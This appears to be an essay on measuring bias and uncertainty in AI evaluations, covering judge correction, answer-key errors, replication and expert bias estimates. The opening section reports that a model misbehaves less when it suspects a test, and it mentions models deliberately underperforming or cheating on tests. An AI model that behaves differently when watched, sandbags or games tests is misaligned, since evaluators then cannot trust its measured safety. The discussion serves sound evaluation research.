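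Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test in Claude Opus 4.6, then repeated its behavioral tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's report that this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic's ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it is. But Anthropic offers another explanation, that the model recognizes misuse partly by suspecting a test. If so, the same suspicion would also protect real users, and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is.

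A simple formula shows how the bias arises. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r*₀ when it doesn't suspect a test and *r*₁ when it does. If it suspects a test in a share *q* of the cases, the evaluator will observe

**measured rate = *r*₀ − *q*(*r*₀ − *r*₁)**

With *r*₀ at 10%, *r*₁ at 2% and *q* at 30%, the measured rate is 7.6%. If the next model suspects a test in 80% of cases, the measured rate falls to 3.6%. Assuming neither model ever suspects a test in ordinary use, both misbehave equally often there. As newer models get better at recognizing tests, part of any apparent improvement in their behavior could come from a rise in *q*.

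The bias can also go the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it realizes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In tests of ability, a model may lower its score by deliberately underperforming or raise it by using its knowledge of the test to cheat.

An evaluator with access to a model's internal activity can estimate this bias, as Anthropic did, but most outside evaluators don't have that access. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions one who, with no estimate of the bias, declined to assess a model's alignment at all because the model appeared to recognize the test.

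### The same faulty questions

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains and many people use to compare AI models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the findings, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, these were 42% of the original 350 problems, and the corrected set has 338.

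If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, whoever runs the test. Suppose a share *e* of the problems have wrong keys, and a model can solve a share *p* of all the problems. If it never gives a wrong answer that happens to match the key, its score is

***p* × (1 − *e*)**

If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, a model that can solve 30% of the problems scores 24%, and one that can solve 90% scores 72%. The stronger model loses 18 points and the weaker one only 6, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't cancel the shared error the way it would if both lost the same amount. The measured gap is 48 points instead of 60, though the ranking is still correct.

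FrontierMath's correction seems to fit this pattern. Digital Applied's company blog post *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly the same. An assessor who used the old version only to choose the best model would have lost little, but one who used it to decide whether models had reached a given level of ability could have been badly misled.

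The evaluators all used the same keys, so agreement between them would not have revealed the errors. Their agreement would also have made the average look too reliable. Suppose each evaluator's result has a typical shared error of 5 points and a typical independent error of 5 points, which combine to 7.1. The average of five evaluators' results then has a typical error of √(5² + 5²/5), or 5.5 points. An assessor who treated all the error as independent would calculate 7.1/√5, or 3.2.

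The choice of problems is also a source of error that evaluators share. The hardest part of FrontierMath now has 43 problems. If ten evaluators run the same model on all of them, their combined results still cover only 43 problems.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Any advantage this gives OpenAI would apply only to its own models, so it would bias comparisons with other developers rather than affect everyone's results.

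People can find and fix a wrong answer key, but they can't fix the lack of a known outcome, like an election count, to check dangerous-capability evaluations against. Until somebody checks the questions, though, the assessor has to allow for a shared error of unknown size.

### Tests that still fit the standard methods

The formulas still work for simple question-and-answer AI tests with many items, reliable answer keys and repeated runs. GPQA Diamond comes close to meeting these conditions. Its questions have fixed answers, and a model needs no tools to answer them. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one of OpenAI's models, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences weren't statistically significant. Developers' own scores also generally match those from independent runs.

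For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, which is larger than the prompt-related biases an assessor usually has to worry about. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test and publishes the standard errors on its benchmarking hub. If half the variance comes from differences between questions and half from random variation between runs, 16 runs reduce the standard error to 2.2 points. Further runs would barely reduce it, because the questions stay the same. If the assessor cares only about these 198 questions, the standard error after 16 runs is about half a point.

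Test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, which would bias its score upward, and repeated runs can't reveal that. Scoring rules can also bias results, even on a multiple-choice test. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. Epoch AI attributes this to answers in the wrong format, which earned no credit.

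## What can stand in for a missing track record?

When nobody has scored an evaluator's past results, an assessor can estimate its bias in other ways. People can mark part of the test by hand, somebody else can repeat the test, or experts can judge how large the bias might be. Sometimes the assessor only needs to know whether the bias could be large enough to change the decision.

### Marking a sample by hand

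Many AI evaluations have no answer key, so the evaluator uses a second AI model, an *AI judge*, to decide whether each answer passes. People can mark some of the same answers, which then form a *calibration set*. This set works like a track record created for the purpose, with the human verdicts as the ground truth.

The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Together they determine the pass rate it reports:

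**judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

**true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 60% of a model's answers. The true pass rate is 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 571 are correct, and the judge passes 514 of them. It also passes 86 of the 429 wrong ones, for a total of 600.

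The error is 3 points only at this pass rate. The same judge would report 34% for a model with a true rate of 20%, and 83% for one with a true rate of 90%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that imperfect judges generally overstate low scores and understate high ones, which shrinks the differences between models.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human marks more directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's average and add the average difference between human and judge:

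**estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample**

If people pass 55 answers in a sample of 100 and the judge passes 58, the judge's 60% becomes 57%. With *n* answers in the human sample and *N* others that only the judge has marked, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

**1.96 × √( variance of (judge − human)/*n* + variance of the judge's marks/*N* )**

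The first term usually dominates because human marks are scarce, but it is small when the judge and the humans seldom disagree. *PPI++* (2023) refines the original method by giving the judge a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its marks follow the human ones. Without this weight, an inaccurate judge can make the estimate worse than one based on the human marks alone.

The table continues the example, with 1,000 answers that only the judge marks and 100 randomly chosen ones that people mark too.

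| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | 60% | ±3.0 |
| 100 human marks alone | 57% | ±9.7 |
| Correction for error rates | 57% | ±10.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 57% | ±8.0 |
| The same, with a weight on the judge | 57% | ±7.2 |

The only biased estimate has the narrowest margin. Using the judge with the best weight makes 100 human marks as informative as about 183 without it. Correcting for error rates is less precise here than ignoring the judge, because the correction has to estimate both rates from the same 100 answers.

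### Can one calibration set serve several models?

An evaluator who corrects for the judge's error rates can measure them once and reuse them for other models, without any new human marks. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction to prediction-powered inference partly because it remains valid when the test differs from the calibration set. But that holds only if the judge has the same error rates in both.

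Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting an AI judge's marks with shared error rates can make a comparison less accurate. He used AI judges to compare two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on examination questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but one judge's uncorrected marks put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction with shared error rates, it was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

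The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where random guessing would give 1. The correction divides by the excess over 1, so a small excess magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. With separate human marks for each model, the weighted form of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too high, and the true difference fell below its interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

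Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each model, but this check can't guarantee a good result. In mathematics, it revealed no clear problem, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind a model it was practically tied with, and the interval excluded zero.

A judge that finds no faults is especially hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that recognized only about a fifth of the fault patterns in an AI agent's conversations with customers. If a judge catches a fifth of faulty conversations and never raises a false alarm, flagging 3% implies that 15% are faulty. If it flags none, the same calculation gives zero, however poor the judge is. But zero flags in 100 conversations would still be compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 15%. To calculate that limit, an assessor needs to know the judge's sensitivity, which takes human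 marks to establish.

### A false finding from a well-matched judge

Researchers often check an AI judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, then analyze its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo demonstrated the danger of this with 860 essays on four topics, written by students learning English. Trained raters had already scored the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (*p* = 0.47).

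Arawjo averaged the scores of six AI judges and compared them with human scores for 30 essays per topic. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.6 counts as "substantial agreement". But a standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002). On a 1-to-5 scale, the judges had scored essays on "Being busy" 0.15 points too high and those on "Distance learning" 0.06 points too low. After correction using the 120 human scores, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31).

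Agreement statistics mainly show whether the judge and the humans tend to give high and low scores to the same essays, so they can miss a small bias toward one group. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, probably because having little random error makes a judge's bias look statistically certain, as a huge sample does for a biased poll.

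Arawjo chose these four topics because their human scores were almost equal, so the demonstration can't show how often judges produce false findings. It does show that the correction works here. In 300 repetitions with different random samples of essays, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time, the intended rate. Analyzing the 30 human scores per topic alone would also have protected a researcher from false findings, but adding the judges' scores made those 30 about as informative as 47 human scores.

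Arawjo recommends at least 30 human marks per group and suggests dropping the judge if the squared correlation between its marks and the human ones is below 0.2. The human-marked answers must be a random sample, since a sample of easy answers would hide the judge's mistakes on hard ones. They must also be answers that nobody used to develop the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing the same cases makes a predictor look too accurate and the intervals too narrow.

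Human marks can correct the judge's errors but not flaws in the test itself. If the tasks are unlike real work, or the model behaves differently because it detects a test, people will mark the same unrepresentative answers that the judge did. Where people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, their marks can't provide ground truth.

### Repeating somebody else's test

A second evaluator can run the same test on the same model. Epoch AI did this for eight developers' scores on the multiple-choice test GPQA Diamond. For each developer, it chose the best-performing model it had tested.

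| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
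| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. Both sets of scores put the models in the same order. But with a standard error of 2.7 points, a single comparison is significant only when the scores differ by more than 5.3 points. If a developer inflated its score by 3 points, the comparison would fail to detect it about 80% of the time.

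Combining the eight comparisons is more informative. The average difference is +0.7 points, and if Epoch AI's standard errors are the only source of uncertainty, the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +2.5. These data are compatible with both zero bias and an average inflation of 2 points.

That interval may be too wide. Epoch AI's standard errors seem to include random variation from the choice of test questions, but the developers used the same questions, which means much of that variation cancels out in the differences. The eight differences have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, well below the standard errors. An interval based on that spread runs from −0.7 to +2.0.

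Mistral's score also doesn't belong in an estimate of developers' bias, because it came from a third party whose result the company endorsed. The seven scores that developers reported themselves were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with an interval from +0.2 to +2.1. This suggests a small but real excess, though seven is a small sample, and leaving out the largest negative difference after seeing the data weakens the evidence. A 1-point difference could also arise without dishonesty if developers know which prompts and settings suit their models.

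An assessor who sees a new GPQA score that nobody has repeated can reasonably use the typical size of these differences, about 1.7 points, as a starting value for the remaining bias *t*. This value covers only errors that differ between the developer and Epoch AI, so it estimates a house effect rather than bias relative to the truth. As Epoch AI acknowledges, the comparison wouldn't capture a bias in its own method. It also wouldn't capture faults in the questions and answer keys, which both sides shared.

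GPQA is also unusually easy to repeat because the model needs no tools. For tests where the harness matters a lot, a second evaluator has to copy the original setup or it will measure something else. Copying the setup checks for mistakes, but it also copies any bias the setup causes.

### Asking experts how large the bias might be

Medical researchers often have to combine studies with obvious flaws whose effects nobody has measured. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed a way to turn expert opinion about such flaws into numbers. They applied it to eight studies of anti-D injections, which stop some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomized trial, and several compared treated women with women from earlier years.

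The assessors first wrote down the question they wanted to answer, including the patients, treatment and outcome. For each study, they then described an ideal version without mistakes in its design or conduct. Differences between the real study and its ideal version are sources of *internal bias*, and differences between the ideal version and the question are sources of *external bias*. This distinction is also useful for AI tests, where careless marking causes internal bias and a harness unlike the one a company will use causes external bias.

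After discussing the studies together, four assessors worked alone. For each source of bias, they asked what effect the study might seem to show if the treatment did nothing. They gave a range that they thought twice as likely to contain the answer as not, which makes it a 67% range. Turner and colleagues chose this level because people judge moderately likely ranges better than nearly certain ones. They treated the middle of each range as the expected bias and half its width as the standard deviation. For biases that simply add to the result, the correction is

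**corrected result = result − sum of the expected biases**

**variance = sampling variance + sum of the bias variances**

These are the same two steps as in a correction from a track record, except that the numbers come from judgment. Turner and colleagues used a separate formula for biases that grow with the size of the effect, such as those caused by a different dose.

Before adjustment, the injections appeared to reduce the odds of developing antibodies to 0.28 times their usual level, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. Adjusting for all the biases changed the estimate only slightly, to 0.25, but widened the interval to between 0.11 and 0.56 and almost tripled the variance on a logarithmic scale. The adjusted result still supported the conclusion that the injections work. Adjustment affected the more precise studies most, and the largest study, whose result had looked very precise,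 lost the most precision.

Reviewers have also used simpler methods. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomized trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and case series 0.2. Such weights are quick to apply, but a reviewer can't use them to express a belief that a study errs in a particular direction.

An assessor could use the same approach if the invented institute had no track record. Suppose its test gives 140 passes in 200 trials, a pass rate of 70%. Experts think lenient marking added between 0 and 8 percentage points, and a weaker harness than the company's own removed between 0 and 6. The expected biases are +4 and −3, with standard deviations of 4 and 3. The combined bias has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 5, so the corrected pass rate is 69%. The 95% interval runs from 57% to 81%,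 compared with 64% to 76% from sampling error alone.

The main weakness is that nobody has tested the experts' accuracy. Cooke's method tests experts on questions with known answers, but Turner and colleagues had no known biases to test their assessors on. The four produced similar final estimates, from 0.25 to 0.31, but this agreement is weak support because all four were the paper's authors and had discussed the studies beforehand. A later analysis of the same treatment, *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, used one panel of three biostatisticians and an obstetrician to judge the internal biases and another of four people with knowledge of the treatment to judge the external ones.

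The sums also assume the biases are independent. Turner and colleagues expect biases to be positively correlated across studies, so they think their adjustment was too small. In the institute's case, a correlation of 0.5 between the two biases would raise their combined standard deviation from 5 to 6.1 points.

### How large would the bias have to be?

An assessor who distrusts such estimates can use a *tipping-point analysis*, which involves finding the smallest bias that would reverse the decision and judging whether a bias of that size is plausible. Suppose the company will use the model only if it repairs at least 60% of faulty programs. The institute reported 70%, so its result would have to be more than 10 points too high to change the decision.

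The company can check that possibility without estimating the bias exactly. For lenient marking to account for all 10 points, 20 of the 140 passes would have to be wrong. If the company checked 30 randomly chosen passes by hand, it would find at least one of those errors more than 99% of the time. If all 30 repairs were correct, that would practically rule out lenient marking as a reason to reject the model.

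The table shows how the answer depends on the pass rate the company needs. The last two columns use the experts' bias estimate of +1 point, with a standard deviation of 5.

| Pass rate needed | Bias that reverses the decision | Chance of a bias that large | Chance that the true rate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +15 points | 0.3% | 1% |
| 60% | +10 points | 4% | 7% |
| 65% | +5 points | 21% | 25% |

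The last column is higher because it includes sampling error, which a simple tipping point leaves out. With only ten trials, sampling error would matter more than any plausible bias. The Wilson interval for 7 passes in 10 trials is 40% to 89%, so the company couldn't be confident of a 60% pass rate even if the test were unbiased.

Epoch AI's data allow a similar check on real rankings. Google's own score for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.7 points higher than OpenAI's for GPT-5. Scores from two evaluators commonly differ by that much, so an assessor shouldn't choose between the models on this basis. GPT-5 scored 15.9 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight comparisons suggests an error nearly that large.

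For dangerous capabilities, the more worrying bias is usually downward. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model succeeds at more than 20% of attacks, and the test gives 5%. The decision would change only if the test understated the model's success rate by more than a factor of four. At low reasoning effort, a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than that, so the developer would need to try stronger harnesses before relying on the 5%.

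A tipping point doesn't show how probable the bias is, and somebody who wants a particular decision can always call an inconvenient bias implausible. Assessors can make this harder by writing down, before they see the result, the largest bias they consider plausible. They also have to consider biases together, since two 5-point biases can reverse a decision that neither would reverse alone.

### Building a record for next time

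An evaluator can also be tested on cases with known answers. Somebody else could train models to have particular hidden faults, mix them with ordinary models and ask the evaluator to find the faults. The evaluator must not know which models are which. If it found 17 of 20 planted faults, its sensitivity would be about 85%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 95%. Its results on the ordinary models would give its false alarm rate. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise naturally, so a good score may overstate how well the evaluator finds natural faults.

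An evaluator can build a track record from ordinary work by registering predictions in advance. Before a company starts using a model, the evaluator could publish a 90% range for the model's success rate on its first 1,000 real software repairs. If the evaluator is well calibrated, about 18 of 20 such ranges should contain the actual rate, and 14 or fewer would do so only about 1% of the time. Predictions can only be checked against observed outcomes, so this method can build a record much sooner for software repair than for rare, catastrophic misuse.

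Registration also makes it harder to leave failures out of the record. In 2025, the evaluation organization METR found in its first experiment that AI tools slowed developers down, though many of its researchers considered AI systems impressive and the developers had forecast a speedup. METR considered emphasizing the error in the forecasts, which it thought more likely than the slowdown to apply elsewhere, but decided to state the slowdown clearly as well. An assessor can't count on every evaluator, particularly one with a product to sell, to report an awkward result clearly.

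An evaluator builds a track record faster by testing many models in the same way. That is one argument for having independent organizations run the tests that developers now run on their own models. Developers have often changed their procedures between releases, so each new score starts a record almost from scratch. Independent organizations could also publish unfavorable results, provided that developers don't control their funding and can't veto publication.

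The main objection to using a single standard harness is that it can understate what a model can do, because developers train models to work with particular tools. This would matter most in safety tests, because an attacker would use whatever harness worked best. An evaluator could answer the objection by publishing scores from both a standard harness and the developer's preferred one, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

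If one organization ran every test, its bias would affect all published results. If two or more organizations tested some of the same models, comparing their results would reveal their house effects. Researchers can also check car safety ratings against injuries in real accidents. Standardized AI testing would make results easier to compare, but without similar real-world outcomes to check against, it could repeat the same mistake for years.
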